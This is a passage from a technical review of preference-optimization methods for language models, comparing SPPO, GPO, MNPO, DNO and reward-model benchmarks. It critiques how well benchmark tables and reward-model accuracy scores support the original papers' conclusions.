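| Scalar, 2B | GPO | 42.21 | 44.20 | 2,151 |
| GPM, 2B | SPPO | 36.06 | 45.61 | 2,498 |
| GPM, 2B | GPO | 37.74 | 48.25 | 2,582 |
| Scalar, 8B | SPPO | 42.55 | 40.92 | 1,948 |
| Scalar, 8B | GPO | 40.37 | 38.56 | 1,969 |
| GPM, 8B | SPPO | 39.45 | 41.64 | 2,385 |
| GPM, 8B | GPO | 38.98 | 41.54 | 3,249 |

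Zhang and colleagues label the lengths as tokens, but AlpacaEval counts characters. Each of the three factors has four matched comparisons, in which only that factor changes:

| Change | Length-controlled: range | Length-controlled: average | Raw: range | Raw: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar to GPM | −4.47 to −1.39 | −3.2 | +0.72 to +4.05 | +2.8 |
| 2B to 8B | −1.84 to +3.39 | +1.3 | −6.71 to −1.20 | −4.4 |
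| SPPO to GPO | −2.18 to +2.20 | +0.3 | −2.36 to +2.64 | +0.6 |

If the only uncertainty came from the limited number of questions, each average would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. The effect of changing the objective is indistinguishable from zero on both measures. The type of oracle has a clear effect, but its direction depends on whether the score adjusts for length.

Chance differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for the policies, and the page for the released policy lists a single random seed, 42. They also don't say which embedding dimension they used for the oracles in these runs. An example in the copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, loads the released 8B GPM with six dimensions.

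### GPM and longer answers

Policies trained with GPM wrote answers 17% to 22% longer than their scalar counterparts' in three of the four pairs, and 65% longer in the fourth. GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers could produce this combination of higher raw and lower length-controlled win rates. Zhang and colleagues highlight the raw win rates, on which GPM leads in every pair, and conclude that it consistently outperforms the scalar model. The length-controlled rates in the same table support the opposite conclusion.

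Neither rate directly measures what people want. Some of the extra length may have been useful, and the statistical adjustment could penalize it unfairly. But a policy can improve without writing more: SPPO with the scalar 8B model raised the length-controlled rate by 19.5 points while the average length stayed within 1% of the starting model's.

Since both types of oracle learned from the same pairs, the data alone can't explain the difference in length. GPM may have learned a stronger length bias, or its scores may have pushed the policy further in a direction that both oracles score highly. Measuring the correlation between score and length for each oracle, as Dong and colleagues did for their reward models, would help distinguish these explanations. Training against both oracles with a length penalty would show whether GPM still has an advantage.

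The policy trained by GPO with the 8B GPM writes the longest answers. In the third round, their average length rose from 2,115 to 3,249 characters, while the length-controlled win rate fell by 1.8 points and the raw win rate by 1.3. A few answers that run on without stopping could raise the average this much, as could a general tendency to write more. In either case, the oracle's preferences did not prevent the increase.

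GPT-4o mini was a second evaluator, and DeepSeek-V2 was another in the earlier version. Using a different judge removes any bias peculiar to GPT-4 Turbo, but it's a weaker check on length bias because LLM judges commonly favor long answers.

### Is GPO better than SPPO?

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO. That holds for the first two rounds, where GPO has the higher length-controlled rate in all eight comparisons, by 2.0 to 4.4 points. In the third round it leads only with the 2B oracles. Both GPO policies trained with 8B oracles got worse between the second and third rounds, by 1.4 and 1.8 points, while the SPPO policies continued to improve.

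Larger steps would explain both GPO's early lead and its later decline. If so, SPPO with a larger $\eta$ or a higher learning rate might have shown the same pattern, and stopping GPO after two rounds would have avoided the decline. When each method is compared at its best round with each oracle, GPO has the higher length-controlled score with three of the four oracles, and SPPO has the higher score with the scalar 8B model.

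With the scalar oracles, SPPO maximizes win rate, while GPO does something very close to maximizing reward. GPO scores 2.2 points higher than SPPO with the 2B oracle and 2.2 points lower with the 8B oracle, and each difference is about one standard error. These results therefore show nothing comparable to INPO's 9.3-point lead over iterative DPO with a scalar model. That lead is more likely due to features that SPPO and GPO share, such as the squared loss and the choice of reference model.

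### RewardBench accuracy and the order of the policies

RewardBench ranks the oracles, from weakest to strongest, as scalar 2B, GPM 2B, scalar 8B and GPM 8B, but the policies trained with them don't follow that order. With GPO, the weakest oracle produced the highest length-controlled win rate, 42.21%, and the strongest came third. With SPPO, the rank correlation between oracle and policy performance was exactly zero. Four oracles are too few for the correlation to mean much, but they differed considerably in accuracy. The scalar 8B model scored 15.7 points higher on RewardBench than the scalar 2B model, while its policies scored 2.5 points higher with SPPO and 1.8 points lower with GPO.

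Raw win rates seem to count even more strongly against the benchmark. All four policies trained with 2B oracles have higher raw win rates than any of the four trained with 8B oracles. In three of the four matched pairs, the policy trained with the 8B oracle gave answers that were 5% to 9% shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

The 2B GPM's place in the ranking is less certain than the others'. The Hugging Face page for the released SPPO policy lists a length-controlled win rate of 35.30%, a raw win rate of 45.44% and an average length of 2,490, all close to the later paper's 36.06%, 45.61% and 2,498. The later figures may come from re-evaluating the same policy. If so, the oracle that trained it could be the earlier 2B GPM, whose accuracy was probably nearer 73 than 82. This could change the order of the two small oracles, but both would still be far below the two large ones.

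Policies trained with the larger oracles do score higher on tests with fixed answers. In the earlier version, Zhang and colleagues ran the policies on six tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. After three rounds, the policies trained with 8B oracles averaged 69.4%, compared with 68.4% for those trained with 2B oracles and 68.3% for the starting model. The policy trained with the 8B oracle scored higher in all four matched pairs, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. With SPPO, the largest gain was about 3 points, on TruthfulQA. The type of oracle made almost no difference.

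Running the same six tests in a second set-up supports this, although the scores changed greatly. The starting model's accuracy on GSM8K was 76% in one set-up and 33% in the other. The 8B oracles again led in all four pairs, this time by 1.1 to 2.9 points. A stronger oracle may therefore have improved the policies in ways that hardly affect AlpacaEval scores. The ranking of oracles also reversed when the test changed, which is a reason not to treat the oracle effect on one benchmark as the effect of oracle strength in general.

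### SPPO with PairRM and with larger oracles

Wu and colleagues had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct using SPPO with PairRM as the oracle. They used the same prompts as the GPM experiment and divided them into rounds in the same way, and their starting model had almost the same score. The INPO experiments add a sixth oracle, the 8B pairwise preference model, but use different prompts.

| Oracle used with SPPO | Parameters | Starting model | Trained policy |
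|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 0.4B | 22.9 | 38.77 |
| Scalar, Gemma | 2B | 23.07 | 40.01 |
| GPM, Gemma | 2B | 23.07 | 36.06 |
| Scalar, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 23.07 | 42.55 |
| GPM, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 23.07 | 39.45 |
| Pairwise model, Llama 3 | 8B | 24.8 | 39.2 |

On length-controlled scores, the policy trained with PairRM beats the one trained with the 2B GPM by 2.7 points and is less than a point behind those trained with the 8B GPM and the 8B pairwise model. Only the policy trained with the scalar 8B model leads it by more than one standard error. PairRM therefore produced most of the same improvement at one twentieth the size of the 8B oracles, which is hard to reconcile with SPPO's results depending mainly on a large or expressive oracle.

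Small differences in sampling or judge version could shift PairRM's figure by as much as the gaps in the table. Wu and colleagues also chose their hyperparameters using PairRM, and these may not suit the larger oracles, whose scores have a different scale and calibration. If the GPM group kept SPPO's published settings, its results could understate what those oracles can do.

AlpacaEval may also fail to show a benefit of the larger oracles, since the policy trained with the 8B pairwise model had a much clearer lead over the one trained with PairRM on Arena-Hard. Judging code and mathematics probably requires a larger oracle than choosing between two chat answers does.

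### Later work on GPM

In 2026, researchers began to treat the parts of GPM's score separately. GPM encodes consistent rankings and cycles in the same embedding, and its training doesn't separate them. Huang and colleagues build on GPM's skew-symmetric score, but separate the scores that rank responses consistently from the cycles. Training one policy with only those scores as the oracle and another with both parts would show how much cycles contribute to a policy. Replacing a separately trained scalar model with GPM can't show this, because the two models also differ in accuracy and length bias.

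*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps GPM as the source of the reward but replaces GPO with online policy gradients. For each prompt, the method compares a group of responses separately in every block of the embedding. It puts the blocks on a common scale, so that one block with large scores doesn't dominate the update, and then combines them with the prompt-dependent weights. If a monitor detects signs that the policy is exploiting a single block, the method changes the weights and limits how far the policy can move. These measures could restrain length growth like that seen with GPO if the length bias were concentrated in one block, but a bias spread over all the blocks would be harder to catch.

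The new method's reported length-controlled win rate, again starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is 56.51%. That is 17.5 points above the 38.98% that GPO reached with the 8B GPM, although both use the same type of oracle. Among the eight earlier policies, no change of oracle or objective produced nearly as large a gain. However, the new method changes the loss, the sampling and the way the oracle's scores enter training all at once. To tell how much of the gain depends on GPM, we would need a baseline that trains a policy with the same online algorithm and a scalar reward model.

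## Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization: comparing objectives in newer experiments

In the GPM experiment, two objectives with the same kind of squared loss performed about equally well. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (September 2025) compares a wider range. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B with their own method, MNPO, and with DPO, SPPO, INPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. They also ran a version of MNPO with three different reward models. MNPO beat the other four objectives on all three chat benchmarks, but its lead on AlpacaEval is too small to measure reliably. The reward models also can't represent cyclic preferences, so the results don't show whether MNPO handles them well.

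### A population of opponents

In a game with $n$ players, MNPO has each policy compete with the other $n-1$. Player $i$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_i \succ \{y_j\}_{j \ne i})\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the probability is the chance that the oracle prefers $y_i$ to all the other players' responses at once. With a scalar oracle, the Plackett-Luce formula gives this probability as $e^{r(y_i)}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r(y)}$ over all $n$ responses. It reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula when there are two.

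The update takes the geometric mean of the opponents' policies and raises the probability of responses that do well against them on average:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y) \propto \Big(\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} \exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} P(y \succ \pi_j^{(t)})\Big).$$

Suppose one opponent produces A four times as often as B, and another produces them equally often. The geometric mean has odds of 2 to 1 in favor of A. If A's average win rate is 0.2 higher than B's and $\eta$ is 5, the update multiplies those odds by $e$, raising them to about 5.4 to 1.

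Maximizing the average pairwise win rate differs from maximizing the chance of beating every opponent at once. A response that beats each of two opponents 60% of the time has the same average win rate as one that always beats one opponent and beats the other 20% of the time. But if the results are independent, the first response beats both opponents 36% of the time, and the second does so 20% of the time.

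A population also makes no difference unless its members differ. If all the players start from the same model and share an oracle, they all receive the same update, and the geometric mean of identical policies is that same policy. The game is then ordinary self-play, however many players it has. The main version of the method, time-dependent MNPO or TD-MNPO, uses earlier versions of the policy as opponents. With a squared distance, its loss is

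$$\Big(\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \sum_{j=0}^{n-2} \lambda_j \log \frac{\pi_{t-j}(y_w)}{\pi_{t-j}(y_l)} - c\Big)^2,$$

with a weight $\lambda_j$ for each earlier policy and a target $c$.

These opponents are earlier policies that enter the loss only as reference models. The current policy samples both responses in each pair, and the oracle compares them. The paper classifies INPO as a three-player method because it has two reference models, the current policy and the starting model. The main TD-MNPO run also has three players, with the current policy and its immediate predecessor as references. In the second of three rounds, that predecessor is the starting model, so the two methods use the same references in that round and can differ only in the weights and the target.

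The target probably differed. The researchers set $\eta$ to 0.0075 for MNPO. If $\eta$ has the same meaning as in INPO, this gives a target of about 67, compared with 100 for INPO's published setting. Using a different starting model, Nan and colleagues found that the same kind of change could move INPO's AlpacaEval score by a point or two.

### ArmoRM as the oracle

The oracle for TD-MNPO was ArmoRM, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it on the reward model of Dong and colleagues that later served as INPO's scalar oracle. They kept that model fixed and trained a new layer to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then reads the prompt and gives each rating a weight $g_k$, so that safety can count for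 more when a prompt invites a harmful answer. The final score is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(r_k(x,y) - \lambda_k\, r_{\mathrm{verbosity}}(x,y)\big).$$

Wang and colleagues included the subtraction because most of the ratings rose with verbosity. They set each $\lambda_k$ so that the correlation disappeared on UltraFeedback's responses, but it could return on the responses of a policy that has learned to write differently.

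ArmoRM scored 76.8 on RewardBench's hard chat category and 97.3 on reasoning. In both categories, it beat the model it is built on by more than 10 points and also beat the pairwise preference model from the INPO experiments, so a scalar model can be more accurate than a pairwise one. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench when it was released.

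ArmoRM does less well on other tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve a model's scores on other benchmarks. ArmoRM scored 90.4 on RewardBench but averaged 67.4 over seven benchmarks, including RewardBench. In the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style, it picked the better response only 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

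The weights in ArmoRM's formula depend on the prompt alone, so each response to a given prompt has one score, and preferences based on those scores can't form a cycle. Yet "Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization" attributes its results partly to the method's "ability to accommodate diverse preferences and non-transitive relationships". The main experiment can't test the claim about non-transitive relationships because ArmoRM's labels contained none. The benchmarks couldn't test it either, since they compare each policy with a fixed opponent or grade its answers one at a time. A direct test would need to compare the trained policies with each other, using an oracle that can produce cyclic preferences.

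### Did the baselines have the same oracle?

The researchers trained the baselines themselves instead of copying scores from earlier papers. They used Hugging Face's DPO trainer, the public code for SimPO and SPPO, and the published settings for INPO. All runs started from the same Gemma model. The researchers report using about 60,000 training examples from Gemma2-Ultrafeedback-Armorm, a public dataset. MNPO used the dataset's ready-made response pairs in the first round and only its prompts in the next two.

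*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* names ArmoRM as the oracle for TD-MNPO but doesn't name the oracle for the baselines. SPPO's original recipe uses PairRM, and INPO's best results came from a pairwise preference model. smiles724's *MNPO Training Pipeline*, the guide to the project's code, covers labelling with both a reward model and a preference model. If any baseline kept its original oracle, the experiment changed the oracle along with the objective.

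The paper's overview of objectives lists DPO and SimPO as offline methods, so both may also have trained without new responses. If so, any gain from using new responses would count as a gain from MNPO.

The methods also differ in how they were tuned. The researchers searched six values for each of two history weights and five for $\eta$, and they say the best settings vary between starting models and even between rounds. They nevertheless ran INPO with settings from experiments on Llama 3.

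### Gains shared by all the objectives

GPT-5 mini judged all the models in the main comparison. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, and the gains are measured from the starting model.

| Objective | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Gain | Arena-Hard | Gain | MT-Bench | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | – | 44.97 | – | 6.49 | – |
| DPO | 54.35 | +4.20 | 45.63 | +0.66 | 6.87 | +0.38 |
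| SimPO | 55.16 | +5.01 | 45.04 | +0.07 | 6.87 | +0.38 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | +5.82 | 43.89 | −1.08 | 6.86 | +0.37 |
| INPO | 56.09 | +5.94 | 48.03 | +3.06 | 6.95 | +0.46 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.27 | +7.12 | 52.26 | +7.29 | 7.03 | +0.54 |

On AlpacaEval, the five objectives' scores span 2.9 points, and their average gain over the starting score is 5.6 points. Even DPO, which scored lowest, achieved 59% of TD-MNPO's gain. The pattern is the same on MT-Bench, with a spread of 0.17 and an average gain of 0.43. On Arena-Hard, by contrast, the spread is 8.4 points and the average gain is only 2.0, because the scores for DPO, SimPO and SPPO barely changed.

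The shared part of the gain doesn't isolate the oracle's contribution, because it also includes whatever any preference training on these prompts would have achieved. The baselines also may not all have used ArmoRM.

"Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization" repeats the AlpacaEval comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where MNPO scored 42.9 and INPO 41.5, a gap of similar size. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the newer Llama 3.1 8B scores only 5.2 on this benchmark, so the Llama 3 scores probably come from a different judge and don't belong in the same table.

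### How large a difference the benchmarks can detect

Near a win rate of 50%, the limited number of questions produces the following uncertainty, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference | Difference needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |

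These figures treat the two models' results as independent. If the shared questions halved the variance of the difference, the thresholds in the last column would fall to 3.5 and 4.5 points.

On AlpacaEval, TD-MNPO's leads range from 1.2 points over INPO to 2.9 over DPO, all below the lower threshold. On Arena-Hard, it leads DPO, SimPO and SPPO by 6.6 to 8.4 points, above the higher threshold, but its 4.2-point lead over INPO falls just short of the lower one. A benchmark would need about 20,000 questions to detect a 1-point difference between independent results at this level of confidence.

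AlpacaEval's standard errors can make its scores look more precise than this. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that these errors were at most 0.26 points for length-controlled win rates in their evaluations, but as high as 1.9 for raw win rates. They explain that the length-controlled figure measures error in the statistical fit, not sampling error, and they don't use it to compare models.

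The MNPO researchers also give means and standard deviations over three runs, with three different judges:

| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.83 ± 0.92 | 41.95 ± 0.13 | 49.95 ± 0.18 |
| DPO | 48.32 ± 1.26 | 43.87 ± 0.45 | 53.98 ± 0.34 |
| INPO | 49.30 ± 0.95 | 47.78 ± 0.14 | 56.16 ± 0.06 |
| MNPO | 54.05 ± 1.58 | 49.21 ± 0.14 | 57.20 ± 0.09 |

The starting model also has a standard deviation, even though it was not trained in this experiment, so the three runs are probably repeated evaluations of the same models, not repeated training. When Nan and colleagues repeated INPO's training, its AlpacaEval score had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.8 points at the settings that improved the model. Repeating an evaluation on the same questions also does not reduce the sampling error in the previous table.

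All three judges rank the four models in the same order, which is some evidence that the ranking isn't specific to GPT-5 mini. But the size of the gaps depends heavily on the judge. MNPO leads INPO by 4.8 points with GPT-4 Turbo, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 1.0 with GPT-5 mini. DPO's gain over the starting model instead increases, from 0.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo to 4.0 with GPT-5 mini.

An ablation on the number of players has similar limits. TD-MNPO's AlpacaEval score was 53.3 with one player, 54.3 with two, 57.3 with three and 57.4 with four. One player means no reference model, so the experiment varies the number of reference models. Only the gain from two to three players exceeds one standard error. The search over weights included zero, so a larger population could be equivalent to a smaller one, and the search had more chances to find a good setting with more players.

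Tests with fixed answers don't need a judge, but small samples are still a problem. TD-MNPO averaged 48.1% on four mathematics and coding tests, against 47.3% for SPPO, the best baseline. It was the only one of these five methods to solve any of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It solved one (3.33%), and without that answer its average would fall slightly below SPPO's. On seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense, TD-MNPO averaged 71.1%, against 70.7% for DPO. That lead comes entirely from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and DPO averages 0.2 points higher on the other six tests.

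### Three reward models in one game

The heterogeneous version, HT-MNPO, trains three policies as players, each with its own reward model (ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward-V2 or Athene-RM-8B). Each policy samples its own pairs, its reward model labels them, and the other two policies serve as reference models. The three trained policies allow a comparison of oracles under one objective.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues found Skywork-Reward-V2 much more accurate than ArmoRM. They trained it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs selected by both human annotators and language models. The 8-billion-parameter version scores 96.4 on RewardBench, and its average over the seven benchmarks is 85.8, 18 points above ArmoRM's. On the hard part of RM-Bench it scores 86.5%, compared with 55.8% for ArmoRM.

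| Reward model | AlpacaEval, two players | AlpacaEval, three players | Arena-Hard, three players | MT-Bench, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 55.43 | 57.63 | 50.93 | 7.52 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 54.25 | 56.01 | 50.34 | 7.40 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 55.71 | 59.64 | 51.17 | 7.07 |

In the three-player game, replacing ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-V2 lowers the AlpacaEval score by 1.6 points and the Arena-Hard score by 0.6. Replacing it with Athene raises them by 2.0 and 0.2 but lowers the MT-Bench score by 0.45. Scores therefore vary across oracles by 3.6 points on AlpacaEval, about as much as they did across the five objectives, and by 0.8 on Arena-Hard, a tenth as much as across the objectives. None of the win-rate differences between oracles clearly exceeds the sampling error.

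An 18-point advantage in average accuracy produced no visible benefit on the chat benchmarks. "Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization" describes the oracle's fidelity as a ceiling on performance, but these results give no sign that ArmoRM's fidelity was limiting performance. The Skywork policy has the highest average on the seven academic tests, at 71.8%, against 70.8% for the ArmoRM policy and 71.0% for the Athene policy. That lead again comes from GPQA alone, and on the other six tests the three policies are within 0.1 points of each other.

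The design probably understates the effect of the oracle. The loss measures each policy's changes relative to the other two, so the policy trained on Skywork labels is partly anchored to policies that learned from ArmoRM and Athene. Training TD-MNPO separately with each reward model would remove this influence.

HT-MNPO doesn't test cycles either, because each policy learned from a single consistent ranking. The majority preference of three scalar models can be cyclic, but no policy here learned from it. The game also has no proven equilibrium, since the players have different payoffs and convergence proofs for MNPO require a shared oracle.

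Adding the third player raised all three AlpacaEval scores by 1.8 to 3.9 points, but it changed the number of reference models and the number of oracles at the same time. Three-player TD-MNPO with ArmoRM as the only oracle scored 57.3, almost the same as the ArmoRM policy in the mixed game, so the extra oracles don't seem to have helped that policy much on AlpacaEval.

### Direct Nash Optimization with a different annotator

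In runs from 2024, Tsai and colleagues changed the annotator more directly. They reimplemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, which applies the DPO loss to pairs that an LLM has scored, and trained a Llama model and a Mistral model for three rounds. GPT-4o scored the responses in one set of runs. In the other, larger open-weight models from the same families scored them, with Llama 3.1 70B scoring the Llama model's responses and Mistral Large 2 scoring the Mistral model's. GPT-4o also judged the benchmark, and the table gives win rates against GPT-4o's answers.

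| Trained model | Annotator | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | none (starting model) | 31.71 | 35.51 | 2,237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B | 40.13 | 47.45 | 3,185 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPT-4o | 45.32 | 48.26 | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | none (starting model) | 6.77 | 5.47 | 1,375 |
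| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Mistral Large 2 | 16.30 | 17.81 | 7,699 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | GPT-4o | 18.44 | 18.53 | 7,506 |

Switching to GPT-4o adds 5.2 points of length-controlled win rate for Llama and 2.1 for Mistral, but less than one point of raw win rate for either. When the opponent is an older version of GPT-4, the length-controlled difference is 11.3 points for Llama and −0.5 for Mistral.

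Even the larger differences may not reflect better judgement by the annotator. GPT-4o is both annotator and judge in half of the runs, which favours the policies trained on its preferences. As in the original method, a stronger model also wrote one of the candidate responses to each prompt, but Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote it in the open-weight runs. In a separate ablation with GPT-4o, removing this response lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6.9 points. If the model that wrote it changed together with the annotator, the response alone could explain Llama's 5.2-point difference.

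Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration once, but three of their Llama runs used nominally the same method, with GPT-4o and the standard 2-point scoring gap between winner and loser. Their length-controlled win rates were 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%. The last run had its own training scripts and a limit of 2,000 steps per round, so the variation isn't purely due to chance, but it is still larger than the apparent effect of changing the annotator.

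Tsai and colleagues also trained Llama with SPPO and online DPO, which would have allowed a comparison of objectives, but both models performed worse than the starting model. They draw no conclusion about either method because they had tuned only the learning rate, which alone moved win rates by 5 to 10 points in their experiments.

Their test of the scoring gap suggests one reason why a weaker annotator can do nearly as well. When the minimum gap between GPT-4o's scores was raised from 1 point to 5 on the 6-point scale, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate rose from 36.6% to 38.1%. The remaining pairs matched nearly perfect answers with very poor ones, and a much weaker judge could probably label most of them correctly.

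## Preference Proxy Evaluations: one algorithm, many reward models

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the same model with the same algorithm nine times, changing only the reward model. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, then compared the nine policies. None of the experiments so far both changed only the oracle and asked the public to judge the results. The choice of reward model clearly affected the ratings, but RewardBench scores did not predict which policies would do well.

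### Nine oracles and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sampled 16 responses from it for each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and the rest from two academic tests. Each of nine reward models scored all the responses. The highest-scoring response became the winner, and the response at a randomly drawn rank became the loser. The drawn rank was the same for all nine reward models. They then ran one pass of DPO for each reward model, with identical settings.

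Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models. The table gives Arena scores from a Bradley-Terry fit to these votes, along with two measures of each reward model's accuracy, in percent. The first is its agreement with people on 16,038 earlier Arena votes. The second is how often it picks a correct answer over an incorrect one on five tests with checkable answers. These two datasets make up the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark.

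| Reward model | Arena score of its policy | Agreement with votes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6 | 69 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6 | 62 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1 | 60 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1 | 64 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6 | 61 |
| None (starting model) | 1178 | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4 | 61 |
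| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6 | 56 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0 | 63 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3 | 61 |

The scores span 44 points. On the usual Elo scale, the best policy would beat the worst in 56% of comparisons. Against an evenly matched third model, their win rates would differ by about 6 percentage points. Each score has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so voting noise can't explain the whole range. Adjusting for length and formatting reduces the range only to 39 points.

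The best reward model raised the starting model's score by 38 points, closing about three quarters of the gap to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The 340-billion-parameter reward model came last, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter version beat its 20-billion-parameter version by 31 points.

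This is good evidence that the oracle matters when the objective stays fixed. But the runs all used DPO, so they fill only one row of the earlier table of objectives and oracles. They can't show what a game objective would have added, or whether it would have changed how much the choice of oracle matters. All nine oracles gave each response a score, so their preferences couldn't form cycles. Training also lasted only one round, so no oracle scored responses from a policy it had already changed. With one trained policy per reward model, chance differences between training runs may account for part of the range.

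### Which scores predicted the ratings

We can use the published tables to calculate how well each offline measure predicts the Arena scores. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

| Measure of the reward model | Correlation with Arena score |
|---|---|
| Choosing correct answers, mathematics only | 0.75 |
| Agreement with individual votes | 0.71 |
| Separating correct from incorrect answers by score (area under the ROC curve) | 0.63 |
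| Choosing correct answers, average of five tests | 0.60 |
| Best-of-$K$ selection, average of five tests | 0.59 |
| Share of model pairs it clearly tells apart | 0.40 |
| Matching people's win rates between models | 0.33 |
| Matching people where it is confident about two models | 0.12 |
| Calibration (Brier score, reversed) | 0.06 |
| Matching people's ranking of 20 models (Kendall) | 0.06 |
| Matching people's ranking of 20 models (Spearman) | −0.05 |

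Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their best measure and a negative correlation for RewardBench. Measures of individual judgements did better than measures of whole-model rankings. For example, Skywork's Gemma-based reward model ranked the 20 chat models almost exactly as people did, but it agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, and the policy trained with it was one of the worst. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an online summary of the study, therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a training oracle and rank correlation to choose an evaluator.

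With nine policies, these correlations are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.71 runs from about 0.08 to 0.93. That correlation also falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which several of the same researchers had helped to develop. The 0.77 is the highest of dozens of correlations, so it is probably too high. PPE also had an advantage over RewardBench because its votes came from the same website as the final evaluation.

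Frick and colleagues selected popular reward models that already scored well on RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect. Their result shows that RewardBench did not identify the best of these oracles, but using a reward model with a very low score could still be harmful.

### RewardBench 2 and training with PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested that wider range. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

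Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection among responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven tests. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged its scores on nine tests. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1.

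| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on data that matched the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

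Very bad reward models clearly produced worse policies. Among the nine reward models in the first row, however, benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points, with almost no effect on the policies after PPO. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores, all built on Llama, produced only a quarter of the average gain of those nine.

A single correlation can therefore be misleading. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and the PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three deliberately poor ones. For the remaining 14, the correlation with the PPO result is −0.81 for the original RewardBench and −0.29 for PPE's agreement with human votes. Most of these negative correlations come from the difference between reward models built on Tulu and those built on Llama, so they don't mean that accuracy itself is harmful.

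Malik and colleagues recommend building the reward model on a model from the same lineage as the policy instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model. That advice may apply less to other algorithms. In the PPE experiment, which used DPO, a reward model built on InternLM2 produced a better Llama policy than several Llama-based reward models did.

Other studies also find that a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the results of selection better than the results of training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy was positively related to policy quality, but generally less strongly for PPO than for best-of-$n$ selection, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies that differed considerably in quality. Benchmarks may predict policy performance better when they match the task more closely. With 17 reward models, *Evaluating and Improving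 Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that scores on a general multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variance in policy performance, while scores on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim for a benchmark of individual users' preferences.

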